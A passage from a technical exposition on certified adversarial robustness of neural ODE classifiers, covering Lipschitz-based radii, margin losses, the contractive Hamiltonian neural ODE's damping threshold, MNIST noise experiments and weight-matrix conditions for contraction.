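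Biases break the cancellation, but not usefully. Suppose the state contributes 2.45e^{−c} to the gap between two classes in the example, and the biases contribute 0.1. At c = 1 the gap is 1.0 and the radius is 0.45, as before. At c = 5 the gap is only 0.116, but the Lipschitz bound has fallen to 0.040, so the radius is 2.9. For an image of the other class, the state contributes −2.45e^{−c}. At c = 1 the gap is −0.8 and the classifier is right. At c = 5 the gap is +0.084, so the classifier is wrong, with a certified radius of 2.1. As c grows, the biases determine every prediction, and the classifier becomes very robust because its output barely depends on the image.

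Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use this effect deliberately. They needed networks with known robustness to test verification software. In one design, an initial part of the network stretches l-infinity distances by at most L_front, and each of D convolutional blocks shrinks them by a factor λ < 1. The correct class's score is a constant Γ plus a linear function of the features that is zero at the chosen image, and all other scores are zero. The prediction cannot change within an l-infinity distance of

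$$\frac{\Gamma}{\|w\|_1\,L_{\text{front}}\,\lambda^{D}},$$

where w contains the weights of the linear function. This is the encoder–flow–head product in discrete form. The radius grows with depth because Γ doesn't pass through the contracting blocks.

Uneven contraction can enlarge the radius without such a trick, provided that the score gap shrinks proportionally less than the Lipschitz bound. For example, with an initial state of (1, −0.8), a row difference of (1, 1) and no biases, the gap without a flow is 0.2 and the radius in the state space is 0.14. If the first coordinate decays at rate 1 and the second at rate 5 over one unit of time, the gap rises to 0.36 even though all distances shrink, because the second coordinate, which had reduced the gap, almost vanishes. The slower coordinate determines the contraction rate, so the Lipschitz bound is √2 × 0.368 = 0.52 and the radius is 0.70.

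A linear flow does nothing here that a better head couldn't do. Merging this flow into the head gives the row difference (0.368, 0.007) and a radius of 0.99 for the same decision boundary. A nonlinear flow can suppress different directions in different parts of the state space, which a linear head can't do. Even then, the distance between images of different classes limits the radius, whatever the contraction rate. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is robust at radius r around two points and gives them different labels, the points are more than 2r apart.

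### What the constraint leaves free

Zakwan and colleagues (2022) write that a loss of expressivity "seems unavoidable" if one wants more robustness, since all trajectories of a contracting system approach one another. Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz bound does not limit expressivity in classification. They prove that for practically any division of the input space into two classes, there is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 whose sign gives the class. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. However intricate the boundary is, moving the input changes this function's value by at most the distance moved. The certified radius is exact for this function because the absolute value of the score equals the distance to the boundary.

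They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on deliberately hard problems. One fitted a boundary in the shape of a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after they assigned the labels at random, so 1-Lipschitz networks can clearly represent a wide range of boundaries.

The constraint matters in regression, where the network has to match values and not just signs. De Marinis and colleagues study how much approximation accuracy the stabilised flow loses in this case, with a head of norm 1 and a bound on the encoder. In classification, the constraint reduces accuracy only when large certified radii are also required. For example, two images of different classes at distance 0.5 can both be classified correctly, but they cannot both have a certified radius of 0.3.

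Neural ODEs have restrictions whether or not they contract. For example, the flow is a homeomorphism, so a model with a linear head and no encoder cannot separate a disc from a surrounding ring unless the state has extra dimensions.

### Losses that produce margins

Since many boundaries are compatible with the same Lipschitz bound, training needs a loss that favors one far from the data. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. In an unconstrained network, scaling up the scores lowers this loss even when all predictions are already correct. Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant must go to infinity as the loss approaches zero. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

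A strict Lipschitz bound prevents this growth in the scores, and cross-entropy then has the opposite problem. Suppose c = 5 in the running example, so that the score gap has Lipschitz constant 0.04. For two images of different classes at distance 5, the correct scores can lead by only about 0.1 on average. With two classes, a lead of 0.1 gives a cross-entropy of 0.644, only slightly below the 0.693 for equal class probabilities, even though both predictions are correct. The loss is almost linear at such small scores, so minimizing it favors a large average gap over a high number of correct predictions. Béthune and colleagues show that a classifier with the largest possible average gap can have an error rate close to one half, even when the classes do not overlap.

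The hinge loss fixes the scale by naming a target radius ε. Let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that M is negative for a misclassified image. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon-M\big).$$

It reaches zero when the image is correctly classified with a certified radius of ε, and it gives no reward for going further.

Tsuzuku and colleagues get a similar effect with cross-entropy by adding √2Lε to the score of every wrong class during training. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, subtract an offset u from the correct score instead, which is equivalent, and add a temperature t:

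$$\ell=t\cdot\text{cross-entropy}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F(x)-u\,e_y}{t}\right),\,y\right).$$

Here y is the correct class and e_y is the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. As t approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss with target margin u. A larger t smooths the corner, so images that already meet the target still influence training. Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by their temperature instead of dividing by it, so a high temperature in their paper corresponds to a low t here.

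Prach and Lampert varied u and t together while training the same 1-Lipschitz convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10:

| Radius targeted by the offset (u/√2) | Temperature t | Clean accuracy | Certified at l2 radius 0.28 | Certified at l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 55.0% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8% | 50.9% | 30.8% |
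| 16 | 4 | 48.2% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

The Lipschitz bound is 1 in every row, so the increase in certified accuracy at radius 1 from zero to 30.8% comes from the loss alone. The best target for that radius is larger than the radius, probably because margins tend to be smaller on test images than on training images. Every column is worse at the largest target than in the row above.

Leino and colleagues build the certificate into the classifier by adding an abstention class. If y is now the predicted class and K_{yj} the margin Lipschitz constant for the pair y and j, the score of the extra class is

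$$F_\perp(x)=\max_{j\ne y}\big(F_j(x)+\varepsilon K_{yj}\big).$$

The extra score is the level that the strongest rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, under a perturbation of size ε. If the predicted class still has the highest score, the prediction's certified radius is at least ε. Otherwise the classifier abstains. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy and always counts abstention as wrong. The extra score depends on which rival is closest to overtaking the predicted class, unlike a single offset applied to all wrong classes.

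For a neural ODE, K_{yj} would be the denominator of the pairwise radius above. It depends on the parameters of all three parts, so gradient descent can lower the loss by reducing the Lipschitz bound as well as by widening the gaps. Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiments on discrete networks suggest that this matters, since their training method raised the median certified radius on MNIST from 0.012 to 1.02. The computed Lipschitz bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find after ordinary training, but only 1.42 times the largest gradient after their training, so the simple product of bounds had become fairly tight.

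Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier can certify a finite set of points with local Lipschitz bounds, some other classifier gives those points the same labels and certifies them all with one global bound. This weakens the case for computing a separate bound around each image, though they caution that training may not find that classifier.

### From l2 to l-infinity

A Euclidean radius gives a weak guarantee against perturbations that change every pixel slightly. For an image with n pixel values, an l2 radius of r guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√n. This is r/28 on MNIST, where n = 784, and about r/55 on CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072 (1,024 pixels with three colour values each).

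The l2 radius of 0.45 from the example becomes an l-infinity radius of 0.016 on MNIST (about four of the 255 brightness steps) and 0.008 on CIFAR-10 (about two steps). Certifying the common l-infinity size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in this way requires an l2 radius of 1.74. An l-infinity radius r is also a valid l2 radius, without any reduction, because no pixel can change by more than the l2 length of the perturbation.

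Tsuzuku and colleagues' median l2 radius of 1.02 on MNIST corresponds to only 0.036 in l-infinity. They compare this with Kolter and Wong's method, which is designed for l-infinity perturbations and needs much more computation. It certified an l-infinity radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same network. Tsuzuku and colleagues' certificate is stronger against changes concentrated in a few pixels. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, changing one pixel moves the image by at most 1 in l2, so a radius of 1.02 rules out every single-pixel attack.

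Changing norms inside the encoder can avoid some of the loss. Luo and colleagues define Lipschitz constants that use one norm for the input and another for the output. An encoder bound from l-infinity to l2, combined with a Euclidean contraction rate and the row differences of the head, gives an l-infinity radius directly. For a linear encoder, the l-infinity-to-l2 constant is at most √n times the largest singular value, which is the value the simple conversion gives, and it can be far smaller. If the encoder reads only one of the 784 pixels, the simple conversion gives a constant 28 times as large. The exact constant is hard to compute for a large matrix, but the square root of the sum of the squared absolute row sums is an easy upper bound. One can use the smaller of this bound and the simple conversion.

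## The contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE

A certificate needs a contraction rate that holds for the trained weights. In 2022, Zakwan and colleagues proposed the contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE (CH-NODE), whose vector field contracts for any weights if the damping is large enough. A short formula gives its Euclidean contraction rate in terms of the weights, but for settings like those in their experiments, the formula gives a rate close to zero.

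### Energy, circulation and damping

The state of a CH-NODE moves according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=(J-\gamma I)\,\nabla H(z,t),$$

where H is a scalar function of the state. In physics such a function is called the Hamiltonian and usually stands for total energy. Here the energy depends on the weights:

$$H(z,t)=\sum_i\tilde\sigma\big((Kz+b)_i\big)+\tfrac12\,z^{\top}(L^{\top}L+\kappa I)\,z.$$

The function σ̃ has the activation function σ as its derivative. For σ = tanh it is the logarithm of cosh, which looks like an absolute value with a rounded corner. The gradient of H looks much more like a neural network:

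$$\nabla H=K^{\top}\sigma(Kz+b)+(L^{\top}L+\kappa I)\,z.$$

Training adjusts K, b and L, which may vary over time. The positive constant κ and the skew-symmetric matrix J (its transpose is −J) are fixed in advance.

For any vector v, Jv is at right angles to v. The term J∇H therefore moves the state along a surface of constant H, while −γ∇H moves it in the direction in which H decreases fastest. If J were zero, the flow would be gradient descent on H with rate γ. In the experiments, J swaps the two halves of the gradient and changes the sign of one, as in classical mechanics, where the two halves of the state are positions and momenta.

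When γ, κ and L are all zero, the model has no damping and is the Hamiltonian deep neural network (H-DNN) of Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), which is one of the baselines in the experiments.

### Falling energy, growing distances

Damping removes energy, so one might expect any amount of it to pull trajectories together. The energy balance along a trajectory is

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial t}-\gamma\,\|\nabla H\|^2.$$

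*Power System Electromagnetic Transient Stability* (Jiang, Lagoa and Li, 2025) includes the first term on the right. Zakwan and colleagues omit it, so their statement that the energy never rises is correct only if the weights are constant over time. If every layer has its own weights, the energy function changes as the state evolves, and the energy can rise.

The distance between trajectories can grow even when the energy falls at every moment. Suppose the system is two-dimensional, with energy H = ½(z₁² + 16z₂²), a J with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and γ = 0.1. A trajectory that starts at the origin stays there. One that starts at (0, 1) reaches about (2.97, 0.02) at t = 0.35, having lost 45% of its energy while almost tripling its distance from the origin. This happens because the curves of constant energy are ellipses four times as long as they are wide, and J moves the state from the short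 axis towards the long one.

This growth is temporary when the weights are constant, but it can continue if they change over time. Suppose the factor of 16 switches from the second coordinate to the first at t = 0.35, when the state lies along the first axis. The state is then on the short axis of the new ellipses, and its length almost triples again. Repeated switching multiplies the distance by nearly nine every 0.7 units of time, even though the damping stays on throughout.

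The Jacobian shows what goes wrong. Write Q for the Hessian of H, the matrix of its second derivatives:

$$Q=K^{\top}DK+L^{\top}L+\kappa I.$$

D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes, each between 0 and a bound S. The Jacobian of the vector field is (J − γI)Q, and its symmetric part is

$$-\gamma Q+\tfrac12\,(JQ-QJ).$$

If J and Q commute, the second term vanishes and any positive damping gives contraction. They generally don't commute, because a rotation followed by an uneven stretch differs from the same stretch followed by the rotation. This difference can make the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part positive. In the example, the symmetric part has rows (−0.1, 7.5) and (7.5, −1.6), and its largest eigenvalue is about 6.7.

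For a quadratic energy with constant weights, measuring distance with Q itself as the weight matrix avoids the problem. Distances in that norm shrink for every γ > 0, but this introduces an overshoot constant, which is 4 in the example. In a neural network, Q changes with the state and with time, so no single norm of this kind is available.

Jiang and colleagues prove, without restricting J, that the energy converges to the same value along every trajectory if the damping matrix is constant and positive definite and the Hamiltonian is uniformly convex. Their notion of contraction assigns distance zero to any two states on the same energy-preserving orbit. This suits a power grid, whose steady state is an oscillation, but not a classifier, because the head may give two states on the same orbit different labels.

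### How much damping is enough

The remedy is to bound how unevenly the energy surface can curve. Let c₁ and c₂ be numbers such that every eigenvalue of Q lies between them at every state and time. Since the slopes lie between 0 and S, one can take

$$c_1=\inf_t\lambda_{\min}(L^{\top}L)+\kappa,\qquad c_2=\sup_t\big(\lambda_{\max}(L^{\top}L)+S\,\|K\|^2\big)+\kappa.$$

K does not appear in c₁ because the slope of a tanh unit is almost zero when its input is large, and K then adds almost nothing to the curvature. The model therefore needs κ, without which the lower bound would be zero when L = 0.

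The threshold takes only a few lines to derive. Write m = (c₁ + c₂)/2 for the midpoint of the two bounds and d = (c₂ − c₁)/2 for half their distance. Then Q = mI + X, where the symmetric matrix X has norm at most d. For a unit vector v,

$$\langle(J-\gamma I)Qv,\,v\rangle=-\gamma m+\langle Xv,\,(J-\gamma I)^{\top}v\rangle\le-\gamma m+d\sqrt{\gamma^2+\|J\|^2}.$$

The square root is a bound on the length of (J − γI)ᵀv, since Jv and v are at right angles. The flow therefore contracts in the Euclidean norm at rate

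$$c=\gamma m-d\sqrt{\gamma^2+\|J\|^2},$$

provided that this number is positive. Squaring and using m² − d² = c₁c₂ turns the proviso into a threshold for the damping:

$$\gamma>\frac{\|J\|\,(c_2-c_1)}{2\sqrt{c_1c_2}}.$$

The threshold depends on c₁ and c₂ only through the ratio c₂/c₁. If they are equal, any damping is enough. If c₂ is much larger, the threshold is about half the square root of the ratio, times ‖J‖. In the ellipse example, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 16, so the threshold is 1.875. The symmetric part of that Jacobian becomes negative definite at exactly this value, so no lower threshold could work for every Hessian within the same bounds.

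Theorem 1 of Zakwan and colleagues states the condition differently. With α = d/m and a number ε > 0 such that α² + ε < 1, they require

$$\gamma\ge\|J\|\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2+\epsilon}{1-\alpha^2-\epsilon}}.$$

As ε approaches zero, the right side approaches the threshold above, because 1 − α² = c₁c₂/m².

Their proof uses a matrix inequality. With F = J − γI, they look for a positive number ν such that

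$$\nu(F+F^{\top})+(\alpha^2+\epsilon)I+\nu^2FF^{\top}\preceq0.$$

The first term is −2νγI, and FFᵀ is at most γ² + ‖J‖² times the identity. It is therefore enough that

$$-2\nu\gamma+\alpha^2+\epsilon+\nu^2\big(\gamma^2+\|J\|^2\big)\le0.$$

The left side is smallest at ν = γ/(γ² + ‖J‖²), where it equals α² + ε − γ²/(γ² + ‖J‖²). This is zero or negative exactly when γ satisfies the theorem's condition. A standard result on block matrices, the Schur complement lemma, then gives the equivalent form

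$$\begin{pmatrix}\nu(F+F^{\top})+(\alpha^2+\epsilon)I&\nu F\\ \nu F^{\top}&-I\end{pmatrix}\preceq0.$$

The last step of the proof derives contraction from this inequality and the Hessian bounds, using a proposition from control theory. *On contraction of time-varying port-Hamiltonian systems* (Barabanov, Ortega and Pyrkin, 2019) identifies classes of port-Hamiltonian systems that are contracting. A port-Hamiltonian system is a damped Hamiltonian system that exchanges energy with its surroundings through "ports", and a CH-NODE is such a system without ports. The paper's conditions for contraction are linear matrix inequalities, which a computer can check efficiently, but for a CH-NODE the special form of F lets one solve the inequality by hand.

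The 2019 work extends a theorem that Yaghmaei and Yazdanpanah published in 2017. This line of research aims to make a physical system follow a prescribed trajectory, according to *Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Dissipation Potential* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026). If the controlled system contracts and the desired trajectory is one of its solutions, every other solution converges to that trajectory.

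Javanmardi, Borja and colleagues (2023), in *Robust trajectory tracking for underactuated mechanical systems without velocity measurements*, restate the 2017 theorem. It also needs upper and lower bounds on the Hessian, together with a condition on the eigenvalues of a larger matrix built from F and the two bounds. It covers any constant F whose eigenvalues have negative real parts, even if F has no positive semidefinite damping matrix. For F = J − γI, the eigenvalue condition works out to

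$$\gamma>\frac{\|J\|\,(c_2-c_1)}{\sqrt{c_1(2c_2-c_1)}}.$$

When c₁ is much smaller than c₂, this is about 1.4 times the CH-NODE threshold. The lower threshold comes from measuring the Hessian's deviation from the midpoint of its range instead of from the top.

### The Euclidean rate is ρ/2

The ε in Theorem 1 cannot in general be the contraction rate, although it is called that. Doubling H doubles the speed of the flow and therefore every rate, but it leaves α unchanged, so the theorem still allows the same ε.

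The decay rate ε can be far too high. With K = 0, L = 0, κ = 0.0004, ‖J‖ = 1 and γ = 1, we get α = 0, and ε = 0.5 satisfies the theorem's condition. But the field is 0.0004(J − I)z, and every distance shrinks exactly like e^{−0.0004t}, so no overshoot constant makes e^{−0.5t} a valid bound for all times.

For a certificate one should use Theorem 2, which bounds the derivative of the final state with respect to an earlier one:

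$$\left\|\frac{\partial z(T)}{\partial z(T-t)}\right\|\le e^{-\rho t/2},\qquad \rho=\frac{\epsilon\,m\,(\gamma^2+\|J\|^2)}{\gamma}.$$

At t = T, this bounds the derivative of the whole flow. The bound holds at every initial state, so integrating along the straight line between two initial states gives a Lipschitz constant of at most e^{−ρT/2}. The norm is Euclidean and the overshoot constant is 1, so the radius formula can use this constant without modification.

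The proof follows a gradient vector w as backpropagation carries it from time T back to T − t. Such a vector obeys dw/dt = QFᵀw, with t now counting backwards from T. Applying the block matrix inequality to the pair (w, Xw/m), and using ‖Xw‖ ≤ d‖w‖, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2\le-\rho\,\|w\|^2.$$

The squared length decays at rate ρ, so the length decays at rate ρ/2. In the example with K = 0, ρ/2 is 0.0002, which is half the true rate and therefore a conservative estimate.

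The largest ε that a given γ allows is γ²/(γ² + ‖J‖²) − α². With this ε, ρ/2 lies between c/2 and c, where c is the directly derived rate. A smaller ε weakens the bound without changing the network.

### Working the numbers

For MNIST, Zakwan and colleagues set L = 0 and κ = 0.0004. Their activation function is tanh, with slope bound S = 1, and their J has norm 1. They do not report the norms of the trained K, so suppose that ‖K‖ = 1. Then c₁ = 0.0004 and c₂ = 1.0004, and the threshold is

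$$\gamma>\frac{1}{2\sqrt{0.0004\times1.0004}}\approx25.$$

At γ = 50, twice the threshold, the largest allowed ε is about 0.0012, and ρ/2 is about 0.015. The deepest network has 12 layers with a step of 0.1, so T = 1.2. Over that time the flow is guaranteed to shrink distances by at least about 2%, a factor of e^{−0.018} ≈ 0.982. For the same margin, encoder and head, the certified radius would be about 2% larger than with a non-expansive flow.

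A different ‖K‖ doesn't change the picture much, but a different κ does. The table uses L = 0, S = 1 and ‖J‖ = 1, with γ always at twice its threshold and the rate taken from the direct formula:

| κ | ‖K‖ | Threshold for γ | Guaranteed rate | Bound on the flow's stretch at T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 1 | 25 | 0.015 | 0.98 |
| 0.0004 | 3 | 75 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
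| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

A larger κ looks like an easy improvement, but it mostly isn't one for certification. With L = 0 the rate can be written as

$$c=\gamma\kappa-d\left(\sqrt{\gamma^2+\|J\|^2}-\gamma\right).$$

The first term comes from the part of the field that pulls every state towards the origin at the same relative speed. The second term is the most that the trained part, which contains K, can stretch distances, and it is never negative. So the guaranteed contraction comes entirely from the uniform pull, which does not by itself enlarge a certified radius.

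The damping does limit the stretching. For ‖K‖ = 1, the trained part can stretch distances at a rate of up to 0.5 without damping, or by 82% over T = 1.2. At γ = 50, the maximum rate falls to 0.005, or 0.6% over the same time. For the purposes of a certificate, such a CH-NODE is very nearly non-expansive.

The actual contraction may be much stronger than the guarantee, because the bound has to hold for the least favourable combination of slopes. At γ = 50, a direction in which all units are saturated shrinks at a rate of about 0.02, but if K is orthogonal and no unit is saturated, every direction shrinks at a rate of about 50.

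These figures describe the exact flow, and whether Euler steps of 0.1 preserve the guarantee is a separate question.

### Gradients and the damping during training

Theorem 2 was motivated by the problem of exploding gradients in training. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss by the derivative of the final state with respect to each earlier state. If the norm of that derivative grows with depth, the gradients explode and training becomes unstable. In a CH-NODE, the norm never exceeds 1, for any depth and any weights. Earlier work achieved similar bounds by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, which adds computation to each training step.

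The theorem gives no lower bound on the gradients, so they may still vanish. Strong contraction makes this likely, because the dynamics that shrink perturbations in the forward pass also shrink gradients in the backward pass. Galimberti and colleagues designed the undamped H-DNN to guarantee that gradients do not vanish, and adding damping removes that guarantee.

Zakwan and colleagues checked the gradient bound on a small dataset of points in two concentric circles. Their network had 16 layers, a two-dimensional state and a step of 0.000625, so that T = 0.01. They set κ = 0.04 and ε = 10⁻⁹. Throughout training, the norm of the derivative stayed between 0.3214 and 1, and the trained network classified 99.12% of the test points correctly. With ε that small, the theoretical bound is practically 1 unless γ or K is very large, so the measured minimum of 0.3214 shows that a trained flow can contract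 much more than the bound guarantees.

The threshold for γ depends on K and L, which change with every training step. Zakwan and colleagues therefore update the weights by backpropagation with the current γ, then recompute c₁ and c₂ from the new weights and reset γ and ε so that the theorem's condition holds again. With L = 0 and κ fixed, c₁ never changes, and the threshold is roughly 25‖K‖ for the MNIST settings.

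This procedure guarantees a contracting flow after every complete round, so training can stop after any of them. Methods that only add a training penalty give no such guarantee. There is no proof that the alternation converges, although it did in all the reported experiments. Each reset of γ also changes the function that the network computes, so the final model differs slightly from the one whose loss was last measured.

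### Six points in the plane

The first experiment has a two-dimensional input and six training points, three per class. Zakwan and colleagues trained a plain neural ODE and a CH-NODE with constant weights, each followed by a linear head with a softmax. Both models classified all six points correctly. The researchers then drew a disc of the same radius around each training point and looked for the largest radius at which every disc kept the right label throughout. This radius was 0.21 for the plain model and 0.7 for the CH-NODE.

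The paper's plots show why the plain model did worse. Its flow stretched the discs around the middle points of one class into long, thin shapes that crossed the decision boundary. The CH-NODE kept the images of the discs compact.

These radii are empirical, found by following perturbed points through the two trained flows rather than calculated from a margin and the bound in Theorem 2. The comparison also uses only one trained model of each kind, on a problem small enough to plot.

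### Digits with added noise

On MNIST, Zakwan and colleagues compared the CH-NODE with an H-DNN and a residual network (ResNet), each with 4, 8 or 12 layers. All three had a convolutional encoder and a softmax output layer. The H-DNN and the CH-NODE used a step of 0.1, while the ResNet added the full output of tanh(Kz + b) at every layer.

The researchers tested the networks on clean images and on two kinds of corrupted ones. Gaussian noise had variance 0.05 or 0.2, which is a standard deviation of 0.22 or 0.45 per pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turned 5% or 20% of the pixels black or white. The figures for noisy images are averages over ten noisy copies of the 10,000 test images:

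| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, variance 0.05 | Gaussian, variance 0.2 | Salt and pepper, 5% | Salt and pepper, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ResNet | 97.01% | 63.00% | 52.56% | 59.80% | 42.02% |
| 4 | H-DNN | 94.60% | 31.12% | 26.65% | 30.52% | 23.83% |
| 4 | CH-NODE | 92.38% | 81.30% | 77.69% | 79.86% | 63.84% |
| 8 | ResNet | 97.28% | 32.99% | 30.56% | 30.27% | 28.11% |
| 8 | H-DNN | 95.17% | 60.80% | 49.88% | 61.15% | 45.62% |
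| 8 | CH-NODE | 89.01% | 86.33% | 81.85% | 84.22% | 72.18% |
| 12 | ResNet | 96.86% | 39.13% | 34.04% | 41.04% | 29.80% |
| 12 | H-DNN | 95.23% | 26.79% | 23.53% | 27.48% | 22.75% |
| 12 | CH-NODE | 89.76% | 85.68% | 80.97% | 84.88% | 72.82% |

The CH-NODE had the highest accuracy under every kind of noise at every depth, usually by a wide margin. The H-DNN is the fairer comparison because it differs from the CH-NODE only in the damping and the small κ term. With 12 layers and the weaker Gaussian noise, the CH-NODE lost 4 points of accuracy and the H-DNN lost 68.

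The CH-NODE sacrifices clean accuracy, scoring 4.6 points below the ResNet when both had 4 layers and 8.3 points below when both had 8, where it made four times as many errors as the ResNet. A linear classifier gets about 92% on MNIST, which the CH-NODE barely matched with 4 layers and fell below with more. Its accuracy on the training images was just as low (89.55% with 8 layers, against 99.12% for the ResNet), so overfitting is not the cause.

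A Lipschitz bound alone does not force such a loss, so the damping is the likely cause. If γ is near 50, the exact flow almost erases differences in unsaturated directions, including those that distinguish one digit from another.

The baselines' accuracy changes erratically with depth. Under the weaker Gaussian noise, the H-DNN's accuracy goes from 31% to 61% and back to 27% as layers are added, and the ResNet's from 63% to 33% to 39%. These figures are averages over ten draws of the noise, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. That variation can be large. In the 2025 experiments by Zakwan and colleagues, which repeated the training with ten random seeds, a plain neural ODE's accuracy under Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 23 points. The CH-NODE's lead is too consistent to be an accident of training, but its exact size may well depend on the training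 run.

None of these figures is a certified accuracy, or even an accuracy under attack. If an image is at l2 distance 0.5 from a flat decision boundary, Gaussian noise of variance 0.05 moves it across the boundary only 1.3% of the time. A network could therefore do very well in the table even if most of its images were that close to the boundary. The 2022 paper leaves adversarial attacks to later work.

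Turning the guarantee into a certificate would require γ, the norms of K, and the missing bounds on the encoder and the head. Nothing in the training keeps the encoder or the head from stretching distances. The certificate would also still involve the dense matrix K, which acts on the whole state at once. In 2025, Zakwan and colleagues wrote that extending the Hamiltonian design to convolutional neural ODEs "is not straightforward", and they instead placed conditions on the weights of a simpler vector field.

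## Contraction from conditions on the weight matrices

Many neural ODE classifiers use a simpler vector field than the CH-NODE, consisting of one ordinary network layer:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\sigma(Az+b).$$

Here A is the weight matrix, b is the bias, and the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. This form alone does not make the flow contract, so any guarantee of contraction has to come from the entries of A.

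By the chain rule, the Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. Its i-th entry is the derivative of σ at the i-th coordinate of Az + b. The slopes change as the state moves, but they stay within the slope bounds of the activation function. If those bounds are m and 1, the flow satisfies the one-sided Lipschitz condition with

$$\nu(A)=\max_{m\le D_{ii}\le1}\mu_2(DA),$$

where μ₂ is the Euclidean logarithmic norm. If A is invertible, Az + b takes every possible value, so every combination of slopes strictly between the bounds that the activation can produce occurs at some state. The maximum is then the best constant for the whole state space, and the bias has no influence on it. For a field with two layers, the Jacobian is D₂A₂D₁A₁ and the maximum runs over both slope matrices.

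### Why the smallest slope must be positive

If m = 0, D can be the zero matrix. Then μ₂(DA) = 0, so ν(A) is never negative and strict contraction is impossible. Even a non-expansive flow is almost out of reach. Suppose only unit i has slope 1 and all other slopes are 0. If a_i is the i-th row of A, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA is

$$\tfrac12\left(a_{ii}+\|a_i\|\right).$$

This is positive unless every off-diagonal entry in the row is zero. The worst-case test can therefore certify a ReLU or tanh flow of this form as non-expansive only if A is diagonal, in which case the coordinates never interact. (The slope of tanh never reaches zero but comes arbitrarily close.)

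The papers on this topic therefore use activations with a minimum slope of m = 0.1, similar to a leaky ReLU. This allows contraction but limits its rate. If all slopes equal m, the logarithmic norm is mμ₂(A), so the guaranteed rate is at most a tenth of what the matrix would give without the activation.

Guglielmi and colleagues work out the smallest admissible slope for

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\2&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

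With slopes d₁ and d₂, the symmetric part of DA has diagonal entries −2d₁ and −3d₂ and off-diagonal entries (d₁ + 2d₂)/2. Its eigenvalues are both negative exactly when its determinant is positive:

$$6d_1d_2>\tfrac14(d_1+2d_2)^2.$$

Only the ratio d₁/d₂ matters, and it must lie between 10 − 4√6 ≈ 0.202 and 10 + 4√6 ≈ 19.8. The lower limit is the binding one, so the minimum slope must exceed 0.202. The worst case is a first unit with the smallest slope and a second unit with slope 1. (The paper prints the opposite arrangement, which would become critical only at a slope of 0.051.)

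| Minimum slope m | ν(A) | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | −0.92 | contracts |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | contracts |
| 0.202 | 0 | non-expansive |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | may expand |
| 0 | 0.30 | may expand |

The logarithmic norm of A alone says little about where this limit falls. Consider a matrix with −γ on the diagonal and k and −k off it. Its logarithmic norm is −γ, however large k is. Once the two slopes differ, the off-diagonal entries no longer cancel, and the flow is non-expansive only if

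$$\gamma\ge\frac{k(1-m)}{2\sqrt m}.$$

This is the CH-NODE damping threshold with activation slopes in place of Hessian eigenvalues. For m = 0.1, γ must be at least 1.42k.

The stabilised block of Huang and colleagues has this structure, with a skew-symmetric weight matrix and a small damping factor γ. They prove that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts at every state, but this doesn't imply their conclusion that the norm of the state never increases. With k = 1, slopes of 0.1 and 1 and negligible damping, both eigenvalues have negative real parts, but the logarithmic norm is 0.45.

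Part of the difficulty comes from the Euclidean norm. In the l-infinity norm, a slope multiplies a whole row of A, so

$$\mu_\infty(DA)=\max_i\,D_{ii}\Big(a_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}|a_{ij}|\Big).$$

If every bracket is negative, the flow contracts for any positive minimum slope m, and the worst slopes can be found without a search. Both brackets are −1 for the example matrix, so at m = 0.1 its flow contracts at rate 0.1 in the l-infinity norm, although it can expand Euclidean distances. The three methods below use the Euclidean norm.

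### A sufficiently negative diagonal

The 2025 paper by Zakwan and colleagues uses Gershgorin's theorem. One consequence of the theorem is that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Applied to −ρI − DA − AᵀD, with the least favourable slopes inserted everywhere, it gives the condition

$$-2m\,a_{ii}>\rho+\sum_{j\ne i}\big(|a_{ij}|+|a_{ji}|\big)\quad\text{for every }i.$$

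Because ρ bounds twice the symmetric part, the guaranteed contraction rate is ρ/2. The condition is easy to check because it involves only sums of weights. Every diagonal entry must be negative and large enough in magnitude to outweigh the other entries in its row and column, even when the unit's slope is at its minimum.

For the example matrix with m = 0.1 and ρ close to zero, both diagonal entries must be below −15, but they are −2 and −3. The condition is this strict partly because it gives the same unit a slope of 0.1 on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. If each unit had a single slope in both places, the entries would only need to be below −10.5 and −6, respectively.

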